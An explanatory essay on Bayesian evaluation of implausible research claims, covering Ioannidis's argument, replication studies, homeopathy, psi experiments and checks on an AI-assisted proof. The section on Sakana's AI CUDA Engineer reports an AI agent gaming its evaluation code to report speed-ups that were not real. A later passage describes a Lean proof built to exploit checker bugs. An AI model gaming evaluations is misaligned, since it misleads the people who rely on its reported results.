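| Mass testing, such as gene searches | 1 : 1,000 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The title's claim that "most" findings are false rests on these values and on the observation that large trials make up a small part of the literature. Ioannidis estimated these values rather than measuring them.

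### "Significant at 0.05" and "p = 0.05"

The formula treats every significant result alike, whether the p-value was 0.04 or 0.0001, even though a result that barely passes the threshold is much weaker evidence than the average significant result.

In *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001) simulate a series of drug trials in which half the drugs do nothing. Of the trials with a p-value very close to 0.05, at least 23% test useless drugs, and typically about 50% do. When a drug does nothing, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 1% of its trials land between 0.04 and 0.05. When a drug works, most p-values fall well below that range, or well above it if the trial is too small. Even at the effect size most likely to produce a p-value in that range, only 3.7% of trials land there. The ratio of 16 for "significant" results is much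 higher than this 3.7 to 1 because it includes very small p-values, which useless drugs rarely produce.

Statisticians have proposed several upper limits on the likelihood ratio at a given p-value. Steven Goodman's, from 1999, is the highest. A two-sided p-value of 0.05 means the observed effect is 1.96 standard errors from zero. Goodman compares "no effect" with the hypothesis that the true effect is exactly the size observed, which fits the data better than any other. For normally distributed data, the ratio is e^(1.96²/2), or about 6.8. Nobody could have stated that hypothesis before seeing the data, so the real ratio is lower.

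Sellke and colleagues instead ask how p-values would be distributed if the effect were real. They assume a density of ξp^(ξ−1), with ξ between 0 and 1, which falls steadily as p rises. If there is no effect, ξ = 1 and the density is flat at 1. The observed p-value is most probable when ξ = −1/ln p, and substituting this value gives the limit that Bayarri and colleagues use, 1 / (−e · p · ln p), or about 2.5 at p = 0.05. The limit is almost the same if one assumes that the effect could go in either direction and that small effects are more probable than large ones, which many statisticians consider reasonable before a trial. Sellke and colleagues acknowledge that even this limit is biased against the hypothesis of no effect, because it uses the curve in the family that most favours a real effect.

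| What the agent knows | Assumption if the effect is real | Likelihood ratio | A 1% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant at 0.05 | The study had 80% power | 16 | 14% |
| p = 0.05 | The effect is exactly the size observed | at most 6.8 | 6% |
| p = 0.05 | p-values follow the best-fitting falling curve | at most 2.5 | 2% |
| p = 0.001 | The effect is the size the study had 80% power to detect (one-sided test) | 99 | 50% |

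The last row comes from *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature* (Goodman and Greenland, 2007). It shows that a single study can make a claim with a 1% prior probability as likely to be true as false, if the p-value is small enough and the design is sound.

Ioannidis himself confuses the two kinds of evidence in one example. He imagines a search with 60% power through 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. If a variant's p-value barely crosses 0.05, he writes, the probability that the association is real rises about twelvefold. But twelve is 0.60 / 0.05, the ratio for a result known only to be significant. For a p-value that barely crosses the threshold, the increase is at most 6.8-fold on Goodman's bound and 2.5-fold on Sellke's, so the association is even less likely to be real than he calculated.

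### Did Ioannidis prove it?

Goodman and Greenland agree that the medical literature contains more false findings than many readers suspect, but they deny that Ioannidis proved a majority false. In the shorter, published version of their reply, they say his argument has "a degree of circularity". In his calculations, positive findings are more than 50% likely to be true only for the kinds of study where he set the prior probability at 50% or higher.

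Goodman and Greenland blame the bias term, u, for much of this. A bias of 0.1, which Ioannidis assigns to well-run trials, nearly triples the false-positive rate from 5% to 14.5% and cuts the likelihood ratio from 16 to 5.7. At 0.3 the ratio is below 3. They also object that u combines practices that do different amounts of harm. Suppose a trial of a heart drug finds no significant effect on deaths (p = 0.20) but a clear effect on heart function (p = 0.001). A report that emphasizes heart function over deaths still includes all the evidence. A report that omits the deaths distorts later meta-analyses, but its evidence about heart function is still valid. Only manipulating the data to show fewer deaths creates evidence for a false claim, and Goodman and Greenland think this is much rarer.

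Their most useful warning for an agent is against counting the same weakness twice when judging exploratory research. Ioannidis gives gene searches a very low prior, because any one gene probably has no effect, and then applies a heavy bias penalty. If the penalty reflects only the large number of genes tested, the low prior already accounts for it.

Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any p-value and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. He also pointed out that even with 100% power and no chance errors, the PPV is only R / (R + u), where R is the ratio of true to false claims and u is the bias. In the example with 10 true claims in 1,000 and a bias of 0.1, the PPV is 9%. A positive finding from the field can be more likely true than false only if the bias is smaller than the ratio of true to false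 claims.

Goodman and Greenland are right that this is not a proof, since the answer depends on two quantities that Ioannidis had to guess. But Ioannidis is right that flaws in research limit how much a positive result can support a claim, which is the more important point when the claim is implausible. If some flaw would produce a positive report for one useless remedy in ten, a p-value of 0.0001 does not help much, because it rules out chance but not the flaw.

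Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) argue in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that replication by other teams can raise the ceiling on how probable a claim can become. With a likelihood ratio of 5.7 per study, two positive studies raise a claim's probability from 1% to about 24%, and three raise it to about 65%. This calculation assumes that the teams' biases are independent, which they won't be if all the teams use the same flawed measure or face journals that reject null results.

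The two sides also disagreed about "hot" fields, where many teams chase the same question. Ioannidis calculated that a positive finding becomes less credible as the number of teams grows. Goodman and Greenland object that his formula describes something else, the evidence from all the studies when we know only that at least one was positive. The right number depends on how the study reached the reader. Suppose ten teams each run a study with 80% power:

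- An agent that picks one of the ten studies at random and finds it significant has a likelihood ratio of 16 from that study.
- If the agent hears only that at least one of the ten was significant, the ratio is about 2.5, because ten tests of a false claim have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive.
- If it finds all ten, and nine are null, the combined ratio is about 1 in 77,000, which is overwhelming evidence against the claim.

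If a search engine favours striking results, the agent is closer to the second situation than to the first, even though it sees only one paper with a significant result.

### Estimating the false share from published p-values

In *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate*, Jager and Leek (2013) tried to measure the share of false positives directly. They used a computer program to search the abstracts of all 77,430 papers from five leading journals between 2000 and 2010, and found 5,322 p-values. The p-values of false positives should spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, while those of real effects should cluster near zero. Jager and Leek fitted a mixture of the two patterns and estimated that 14% of the significant results were false. (This matches the 14% of positives that are true in the counting example only by coincidence.) The estimates for individual journals ranged from 11%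 for the *New England Journal of Medicine* to 19% for *The Lancet*.

The weak point of Jager and Leek's method is its assumption that the p-values of false positives are spread evenly. Researchers who try many analyses and report the best one push their p-values towards zero, where the method counts them as real effects. When Jager and Leek simulated researchers who each test 20 hypotheses and report only the smallest p-value, their method underestimated the share of positive results that are false. According to Science News' *To make science better, watch out for statistical flaws*, two of their critics, Benjamini and Hechtlinger, considered 30% a more realistic share, and other problems could push it to 50%. In Simply Statistics' *Is most science false?* (2013), Leek still thought it unlikely that most published research is false.

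The 14% is best read as a low estimate for an unusually select group of results. It also contradicts Ioannidis less than it seems to, since he gave large randomised trials an 85% chance of being right. If 14% of the positive results are false and the likelihood ratio is 16, then about 28% of the tested claims were true. That base rate may be reasonable for treatments that reach a top journal after years of earlier work, but an agent should not apply it to a remedy without that history.

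### What replication projects have found

Another way to estimate the share of positive results that are false is to repeat the studies with new data. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of early genetics research that covered 600 reported associations between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 associations that researchers had studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

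The social sciences do better, with about half of retested findings holding up. Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, reports on a *Nature* study that found similar success rates in economics, education, business, sociology and political science. Hochstrasser (2026), in *Reproducibility isn't everything*, gives the same figure for a seven-year project. Both descriptions fit SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which tried to replicate 274 effects from these fields and psychology, so an agent that retrieves both articles should probably count them as one finding.

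Replications sometimes miss real effects, so more than half of the original findings can be true even when only 50% replicate. Suppose a replication succeeds when it finds a significant effect in the original direction, which happens 2.5% of the time if there is no effect. A 50% success rate then implies that about 54% of the original findings were true if replications have 90% power, and about 83% if they have 60% power.

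*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) tested thirteen methods of judging whether a replication succeeded and found that, with typical sample sizes, none could do so reliably from one original study and one replication. Pooling each original study in the SCORE data with its replication, and correcting for bias in the original, gave a significant effect in 59% to 81% of pairs, depending on the method. The pooled effects were much closer in size to the replication effects than to the original ones. An agent should therefore expect the first published estimate of an effect to be too large, even when the effect is real.

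These rates are rough guides to a base rate. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (2023) points out that replication projects cover only a limited set of preselected findings. A rate from social science is also weak evidence about the rate in homeopathy or drug trials.

Some published results can't be reproduced even from the original data. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) describe 67 teams that tried to do this for 64 articles published in 2024 and 2025. From the final dataset, the teams fully reproduced 58% of the articles. From the raw data, they fully reproduced 28% and could not reproduce 37% at all. Such a failure doesn't show that a claim is false, but it means that nobody can check the choices researchers made while cleaning the data, and those choices can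 introduce bias.

### Homeopathy as a field with no true effects

In all these estimates, bias is hard to separate from real effects. In 2005, Ioannidis suggested measuring bias in a "null field", where no tested claim is true, because the average published effect there would reflect only bias. He imagined a literature that links 60 nutrients to a tumour when none of them affects it. If the studies report relative risks of 1.2 to 1.4, the whole apparent increase in risk is due to bias.

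Homeopathy is the obvious candidate for a real field in which few tested claims are true. As Discover magazine observed, a trial that compares two inert pills should favour each one half the time, yet about 90 of the 110 homeopathy trials that Shang's team collected favoured the remedy. If chance alone decided each trial, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in a billion sets of 110 trials. So either homeopathy works or something is wrong with the published trials.

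*Uncovering Null Effects in Null Fields* (Erdfelder, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Sigurdson, Sainani and Ioannidis (2023) sampled published placebo-controlled trials of homeopathy and found an average effect of 0.36 in its favour. The unit is Hedges' g, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Sigurdson's team attributed the whole 0.36 to bias. If they are right, bias could produce a pooled effect of that size in any field with similar research habits, even if there were no real effect.

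Homeopathy researchers would call this circular, because the design assumes that the disputed trials show no real effect. *Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment*, a systematic review of meta-analyses, concludes from the same kind of evidence that homeopathy has positive effects beyond placebo. Someone who accepts that conclusion would take the 0.36 as the size of homeopathy's benefit.

The objection succeeds against anyone who cites the 0.36 as evidence that homeopathy fails. But Sigurdson's team assumed that homeopathy has no effect in order to measure bias, and chemistry supports that assumption independently of the trials. Similarly, a technician assumes a pan is empty when weighing it to find a scale's error. The assumption of no effect is weaker for remedies at low dilutions.

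Erdfelder and colleagues partly avoid this circularity by estimating the true effect from the trials instead of assuming it is zero. Their model also estimates the proportion of results that get published only if they are significant. The estimated true effect falls to 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.16, so selective publication alone could account for nearly all of the 0.36. They conclude that homeopathy is essentially a null field. The result still depends on their model of how publication works, but a homeopath can dispute that model on grounds unrelated to chemistry.

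*P-curve accurately rejects evidence for homeopathic ultramolecular dilutions* (2019) similarly uses homeopathy to test a statistical method on a case where the answer is known. The method examines the distribution of significant p-values, which should cluster near zero if the effect is real and be spread evenly or skew towards 0.05 if it isn't.

### Missing and altered trials

Readers can detect selective publication by comparing published papers with trial registries, the public databases where researchers are supposed to record a trial's plan before it starts. The comparison shows which registered trials were never published and which papers report a different main outcome from the registered one.

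Gartlehner, Emprechtinger and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the magnitude of reporting bias in trials of homeopathy*, compared trial registries with journal publications. Of 90 eligible registered trials, 34 (38%) remained unpublished at least two years after the cut-off for inclusion. In 14 of the 56 with published results, researchers had changed the main outcome or when they measured it. Researchers had registered 47 of the 90 trials retrospectively, too late to help prevent reporting bias. The team could find no registration for 103 of 193 published randomised trials (53%).

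Gartlehner and colleagues then tested whether registered and unregistered trials gave different results. They used the 19 trials published from 2002 onwards in an earlier meta-analysis by Mathie and colleagues, *Randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials of non-individualised homeopathic treatment*, which had found a small overall benefit and evidence of publication bias in homeopathy's favour. The 13 unregistered trials showed a standardised effect of 0.53 in favour of homeopathy, while the 6 registered trials showed an effect of 0.14, which was not significant. The difference of 0.39 is large, but its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.87, so chance could explain it.

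Several people who replied to *Assessing the magnitude of reporting bias in trials of homeopathy* pointed to that interval. Mathie added that the three most reliable trials in his review were all among the six registered ones, while most of the unregistered ones had a high risk of bias for other reasons. Registration may therefore be a sign of careful research, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from selective reporting.

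Others replied that conventional medicine is no better. One comment compared homeopathy's 62% publication rate with a finding that half of all registered conventional trials fail to report within 12 months. It also compared homeopathy's 25% rate of altered outcomes with 43% for conventional trials. The publication rates are not comparable, because Gartlehner's team gave homeopaths at least two years to publish. The general complaint is still fair, since the study doesn't show that homeopaths report their trials less honestly than other researchers do.

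But two literatures with the same bias can differ greatly in reliability. With 80% power and a bias of 0.1, a positive trial is right 85% of the time if the treatment had a 50% prior probability of working, but only about 5% of the time if that probability was 1%. A level of selective reporting that leaves most positive trials in conventional medicine correct can therefore make the positive trials of an implausible therapy almost worthless.

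### When testing a claim costs almost nothing

Expensive trials filter out some claims, because someone has to think a claim is worth the money. Software that automatically proposes and tests hypotheses removes that filter. Ioannidis warned in 2005 that findings are less likely to be true when a field tests more relationships and selects them less carefully.

Suppose a group tests 100 carefully chosen claims, half of them true. With 80% power and a 5% threshold, it gets 40 true positives and 2.5 false ones on average, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 94%. An agent then adds 10,000 machine-generated claims, of which 10 are true. Testing these adds 8 true positives and about 500 false ones. The group now has 48 true positives instead of 40, but the PPV across all its positive results has fallen to 9%.

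A stricter significance threshold reduces false positives caused by chance, but not those caused by bias. At a threshold of 0.001, if larger datasets keep power at 80%, the machine-generated claims yield 8 true positives and about 10 false ones. But if a faulty data-cleaning step makes 1% of the false claims look positive, Ioannidis's ceiling limits the PPV of the machine-generated results to about 9%, however small the p-values are. When the odds against each claim are a thousand to one, positives can be more likely true than false only if the pipeline's own flaws make fewer than one in a thousand false claims look positive.

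Automation could also reduce one source of bias. Ioannidis noted that massive testing can produce enough significant relationships to report without researchers manipulating their data. An agent can also log every test it runs, including the null ones, so readers can see whether a positive result was one of three attempts or one of ten thousand. They can then follow Goodman and Greenland's advice for data mining, which is to give each candidate a low prior that reflects how the agent found it, and to penalize for bias only when there are actual faults in the data or the analysis.

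## Why can strong evidence fail to make an implausible claim credible?

A small p-value is evidence against chance but not against error or lying, the two possibilities David Hume weighed in his essay on miracles. When someone claims to have seen a dead man come back to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the witness "should either deceive or be deceived" or that the event happened. He would believe the report only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event.

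### Price's lottery

Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's theorem after Bayes died, answered Hume in *Four Dissertations* (1767). He pointed out that people believe a newspaper that prints the winning number of a lottery, although the odds against that number were enormous and newspapers make mistakes far more often than any particular number wins. Hume's comparison seems to imply that nobody should believe a lottery result.

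Suppose a lottery has 50,000 tickets and the newspaper prints a wrong winning number one time in a hundred. The prior odds that ticket 31,702 won are 1 to 49,999. If it did win, the paper prints its number with probability 0.99. If another ticket won, the paper has to make a mistake and print 31,702 out of the 49,999 possible wrong numbers, which has a probability of 0.01 / 49,999. The likelihood ratio is therefore 99 × 49,999, and the posterior odds are 99 to 1 regardless of the lottery's size.

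Now suppose the printer owns ticket 31,702, and whenever the paper prints a wrong number, it prints that one. The likelihood ratio drops to 99 and the posterior odds to about 1 in 500. So improbability alone does not discredit a report, as Price argued, but Hume is right when the errors all favour the same report. Medical trials are closer to the printer's case, because a trial of a remedy has only a few possible findings and the people who run it usually hope for one of them.

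Price also denied that uniform past experience could reduce a prior to zero, because a finite run of observations always leaves some chance of an exception.

Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in the 1810s that the evidence for a claim should be proportional to its strangeness, and in the 1970s Marcello Truzzi and Carl Sagan popularised the short version, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Sagan never defined the second "extraordinary". Deming, who criticised the maxim as vague, takes "extraordinary evidence" to mean a sufficient amount of evidence. A more exact definition comes from the odds form, in which evidence is extraordinary when it would be very improbable if the claim were false. A one-in-a-million claim needs a likelihood ratio of about a million to reach even odds. A large amount of evidence can fall far short of that, as a series of telepathy experiments shows.

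### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

In the 1940s the British mathematician Samuel Soal tested whether Gloria Stewart could tell by telepathy which of five cards another person was looking at. She made 37,100 guesses and got 9,410 right (25%), when chance would give about 7,420 (20%). Her score is almost 26 standard deviations above chance, and in chapter 5 of *Probability Theory* (2003) the physicist E. T. Jaynes put the probability of getting it by pure guessing at about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁹.

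Jaynes still did not believe in Mrs Stewart's telepathy. His disbelief was consistent with Bayes' theorem because the calculation had left out some hypotheses. Soal's assistants might have recorded guesses wrongly, Mrs Stewart might have tricked the experimenters, or the experimenters might have tricked everyone else. Each of these would explain a score of 25% as well as telepathy does.

For example, telepathy might have a prior probability of one in a million, and some error or deception that would produce such a score might have a prior probability of 1%. As the guesses accumulate, the odds of each explanation against chance increase by the same factor.

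| How strongly the data favour both explanations over chance | Chance | Error or deception | Telepathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data yet | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 1% | 99% | 0.01% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 | almost 0 | 99.99% | 0.01% |

Error or deception started out 10,000 times more probable than telepathy, and it remains so because both explain the data equally well. It therefore gains nearly all the probability that chance loses. Jaynes called this the resurrection of dead hypotheses. People don't consider fraud when a subject scores slightly above chance, but an astonishing score makes it the leading explanation.

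In 1978 Betty Markwick showed that Soal had manipulated the records of a similar series with another subject, Basil Shackleton. Jaynes's reasoning does not depend on that discovery. It makes fraud or error probable given what a reader knows, but it does not establish who was responsible. If Soal had been honest, the reasoning would still have been sound, though its conclusion about him would have been wrong.

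### The ceiling on a single study

The last row of the table is an instance of a general limit. Let f be the probability that a study would report the positive result through some flaw even if the claim is false, so that its source reliability is 1 − f. A false claim can also get a positive result by chance, with probability α if the study has no flaw:

**P(positive result | claim false) = f + (1 − f)α**

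More participants and a stricter threshold can shrink α towards zero, but they leave f where it was. The probability of the positive result if the claim is true is at most 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1/f, which gives the ceiling:

**posterior odds ≤ prior odds / f**

With a prior of one in a million and f = 1%, one study of any size leaves the odds at no more than about 1 in 10,000. (Ioannidis's limit on the positive findings of a field has the same form, with the bias term in the place of f.)

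Replications raise this ceiling only to the extent that their flaws are independent. If the flaws are fully independent, the probability that every study misleads is f² for two studies and f³ for three. The next table shows the highest odds a one-in-a-million claim can reach when every study is positive and each has a 1% risk of a misleading flaw.

| Positive studies | All flaws independent | A tenth of the risk shared | The whole risk shared |
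|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 10,000 | 1 : 10,000 | 1 : 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 : 100 | about 1 : 1,100 | 1 : 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 : 1 | about 1 : 1,000 | 1 : 10,000 |
| 4 | 100 : 1 (99%) | about 1 : 1,000 | 1 : 10,000 |

The middle column is the most worrying. Four laboratories may differ in nearly everything and still use the same analysis software, and a 0.1% risk that the software is faulty is enough to keep the odds from rising above 1 in 1,000. After the second study, more studies of the same kind add almost nothing, so an agent gains much more from one study that uses a different instrument or outcome measure, or from an audit that lowers f for a study it already has.

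### Nine experiments on sensing the future

In *Feeling the Future* (2011), the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Eight of them gave significant evidence that people can sense future events. In the first experiment, students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture's position only after they guessed. For erotic pictures, the students were right 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

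Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) published a critique titled *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* in the same issue of the journal. They argued that Bem had mixed exploring his data with testing hypotheses. They also recalculated his results as Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios between two statistical models. Of ten tests, one gave substantial evidence for psi (the usual name for such powers), three gave substantial evidence against it and six were close to uninformative. They suggested a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰ for psi.

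A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the psi model predicts. Bem, Utts and Johnson (2011) replied in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* that their critics' model assigned a 57% probability to effects of 0.8 standard deviations or more, which almost nobody expects of psi. A small observed effect gives little support to a model that predicts large ones. Using a model centred on small effects, they obtained a combined Bayes factor of about 13,700 in favour of psi.

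The reply is fair on this technical point, but the point matters less than it seems to, because both calculations compare psi with chance and leave out Jaynes's third possibility. If there is a 1% risk of a flaw shared by all nine experiments, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100 under any model of psi.

One percent is probably too generous. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated researchers who take four common liberties, such as measuring two outcomes or adding participants after looking at the results. Together these raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 61%. Eight or more significant results in nine experiments would happen about three times in ten billion at the 5% rate, but about 8% of the time at 61%. Nobody has shown that Bem took all four liberties, but the comparison shows that such liberties can make a seemingly overwhelming record unsurprising.

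Pooling more experiments did not settle the matter. In 2015 Bem and colleagues combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and reported a Bayes factor of about five billion. Taken at face value, that would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million claim above 99.9%. But many laboratories share the habits of selective publication and flexible analysis, so the 90 experiments belong in the middle column of the table at best.

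*Raising the Value of Research Studies in Psychological Science by Increasing the Credibility of Research Reports* (Kekecs et al., 2023) describes the Transparent Psi Project, which addressed f directly. A panel that included both believers and sceptics agreed on the design before anyone collected data. Several laboratories then repeated Bem's first experiment. Software deposited each result in a public archive as it came in, and outside auditors monitored the work. Participants guessed right in 49.89% of nearly 38,000 trials with erotic pictures. The standard error is about a quarter of a percentage point, so Bem's figure of 53.1% is about twelve standard errors higher.

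A believer can still propose a much smaller effect, or one that disappears under observation. But the believers on the panel had accepted the test in advance, which makes the second excuse hard to use. If the hit rate had been 53%, this one experiment would have deserved more weight than Bem's nine, because its precautions left so few ways to get that number without psi.

### A lung-cancer trial of homeopathy

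Frass and colleagues (2020) reported a much more consequential result in *Homeopathic Treatment as an Add-On Therapy May Improve Quality of Life and Prolong Survival in Patients with Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*. In this double-blind trial, 51 patients received homeopathic remedies and 47 received placebo, both on top of ordinary care. Another 52 patients served as a comparison group for survival only. Median survival was 435 days with homeopathy, 257 with placebo and 228 in the comparison group.

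An agent that knew only the published report would have seen a randomised, blinded trial with a p-value of about 0.01 for survival against placebo. Sellke and colleagues derived an upper limit that gives this p-value a likelihood ratio of at most 8. A sceptic who initially gave the claim a probability of one in a million would raise it to about 1 in 125,000, even if they trusted the trial completely.

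Norbert Aust and Viktor Weisshäupl, two critics of homeopathy, then compared the article with the trial's registered plan. They reported that the plan, including the criteria for excluding patients, had changed long after the trial began. The Austrian Agency for Research Integrity investigated, concluded in 2022 that several results could be explained only by manipulation or falsification of data, and recommended retraction. Frass disputed the findings. That year the journal, *The Oncologist*, issued an expression of concern, which warns readers about an article without withdrawing it. Journals revise such notices, so an agent should check the current one when it relies on a disputed paper.

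If the agency is right, the trial's likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the probability that the remedies prolong life returns to where it was before the trial. It does not fall lower, because falsified data are not evidence for or against a claim.

In *False Individual Patient Data and Zombie Randomised Controlled Trials Submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021), the anaesthetist John Carlisle examined trials sent to one journal. He found false data in 2% of trials when he had only the manuscript, and in 44% when he also had the spreadsheet of individual patients. The 44% is not a rate for medicine as a whole, because the journal asked for more spreadsheets from some countries than from others. The gap still means that an agent reading only the article has little chance of noticing fabrication, and that a clean-looking report is weak grounds for setting f below 1%.

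### Counting the prior once

A positive trial of an implausible remedy deserves extra suspicion, as Soal's experiments did. But a reader who then discounts the result because of that suspicion counts the implausibility twice.

In a hypothetical case, a remedy has a 1% prior probability of working. Its trial is so large that it would certainly detect a real effect and almost never mislead by chance, but there is a 1% risk of a flaw that guarantees a positive result. After a positive result, the remedy has about a 50% chance of working, and there is about a 50% chance that the trial was flawed. A reader might then decide that the trial is poor evidence and apply Bayes' theorem to the 1% prior using a 50% risk of a flaw. The likelihood ratio would be only 2, and the remedy's chance of working would come out at about 2% instead of 50%. The 50% chance of a flaw already reflects the low prior,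 so this calculation counts the prior twice and wrongly dismisses the remedy.

An agent can still use the raised suspicion to judge the laboratory's next study, on the same subject or another. It can avoid the error by estimating f from facts that don't depend on the result, such as the registration, the blinding and the laboratory's earlier record, before applying the prior.

Scientists judge a study's methods partly by its result. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Jonathan Koehler (1993) gave research reports to advanced graduate students in science and, in a second study, to practising scientists, including parapsychologists and sceptics. Both groups rated a report's quality higher when it agreed with their existing beliefs. The effect was larger for general judgments, such as overall methodological quality, than for specific ones, such as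 whether the randomisation was adequate.

Koehler argued that this pattern may be defensible on Bayesian grounds, although he also gave reasons against judging research this way. A surprising result makes undetected faults more likely, so a judgment of a study's overall quality can reasonably allow for them. There seems to be less reason for the result to affect a judgment of the randomisation, which the reader can check. An agent that scores trials would do better to score details like this with the results removed.

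Even people who count the prior only once can end up further apart after seeing the same study. Suppose the enthusiast who starts at 50% and the sceptic who starts at one in a million both accept a 1% risk that the trial is flawed. After the positive result, the enthusiast puts the chance of a flaw at 2%, and the sceptic puts it at 99.99%. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly, yet they now disagree about the laboratory as well as the remedy. When the laboratory publishes its next paper, on a different remedy, the enthusiast will treat it as strong evidence, while the sceptic will give it almost no weight.

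One result can also move two readers in opposite directions on the claim itself, as Jaynes showed in the same chapter. Suppose both readers give a remedy a 20% chance of working, and after twenty years of small, barely positive trials, another one appears. The first reader thinks such a trial is four times as likely if the remedy works as if it doesn't, and raises the estimate to 50%. The second thinks a working remedy would have produced a convincing large trial by now, so another marginal result is half as likely if the remedy works as if it doesn't, and lowers the estimate to 11%. More trials of the same kind will widen their disagreement. They could make progress by arguing about what a working remedy's trial record should look like.

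### Sakana's speed-ups

AI systems now produce surprising results too, and f behaves differently when they do. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes code for graphics processors. Sakana reported that the agent's programs ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Within about a day, outside programmers tested some of the programs and found that one listed as roughly 150 times faster was actually three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that its agent had found a fault in the evaluation code that let programs avoid the check for correct answers.

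A flaw in a medical trial produces a false positive only if it happens to favour the remedy. Here the agent generated many programs and kept those with the best scores, and a program that exploits a timing fault scores higher than any legitimate one. If the evaluation had an exploitable fault anywhere, the search was likely to find it, so f was close to the probability that new, lightly tested evaluation code contains such a fault, which is high. The prior probability of a real hundredfold gain was also low, because specialists had spent years tuning the standard versions. The reported gain was therefore much more likely to come from a measurement fault than from an advance, and running one program on a separate test was enough to find out.

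### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that such announcements appear every year and almost all are wrong. An expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's written outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". Yet specialists had accepted the proof by 21 November.

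The implausible claim was that somebody had a correct proof that Friday, not that the theorem was true. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Riemann's own opinion that the hypothesis was "very probable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, relays a remark that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist, said in The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) that he "did not see this coming at all". An agent that used the theorem's plausibility as its prior for the proof would have started far too high. One that treated the announcement like the failed proofs that appear every year would have started too low, because Alpöge was a serious number theorist and AI had already proved a weaker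 form of the hypothesis that autumn.

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check down to the basic rules of logic. A small program called the kernel checks them. An AI system could look for faults in Lean, just as Sakana's agent looked for faults in its evaluation, so the weight this check deserves depends on how rarely a false proof passes it.

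Proof checkers sometimes accept false proofs. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes how in July a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem, passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. The proof exploited one bug in the kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its programmer had ported that part of the kernel's code. This is a clear example of the shared flaw in the earlier table.

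The logician Lawrence Paulson wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. Two days later, however, de Moura reported that a search with an OpenAI security model had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Even so, one can't multiply the two checkers' error rates to get the chance that both fail, because that assumes errors occur at random, and the Collatz proof was built to exploit both bugs at once.

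By November the checks were stronger. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) introduced con-leche, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof of its own consistency, and con-ron, a version in another programming language. Any bug left in the software that runs con-leche is unlikely to exist in the software that runs con-ron.

A proof can also be correct but prove the wrong statement. Kevin Buzzard's example, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), is two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but are trivially false because Lean counts zero as a natural number. He adds that of 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

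The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through the possible failures in turn:

- The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's standard library, where experts had vetted it before this proof existed.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
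- Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other programmers all accepted the export.

Alpöge's exported files were inert data, so they could not interfere with the programs that checked them. Sakana's evaluation lacked that protection. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own checks at the University of Waterloo finished on 21 November with no errors in any of the 175,187 files.

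If the announcement had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, raising it to 99% would require the whole procedure to accept a false proof less than about once in 100,000 times. Lean's track record could not establish that. On the first day, Aaronson bet that the proof would stand, partly because no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction, while several without certificates had. But even if 1% of certificates were false, 290 results would all hold up about one time in twenty, and a 1% failure rate would raise the announcement's probability to only 9%. The remaining confidence has to come from how the checkers work and how differently people built them.

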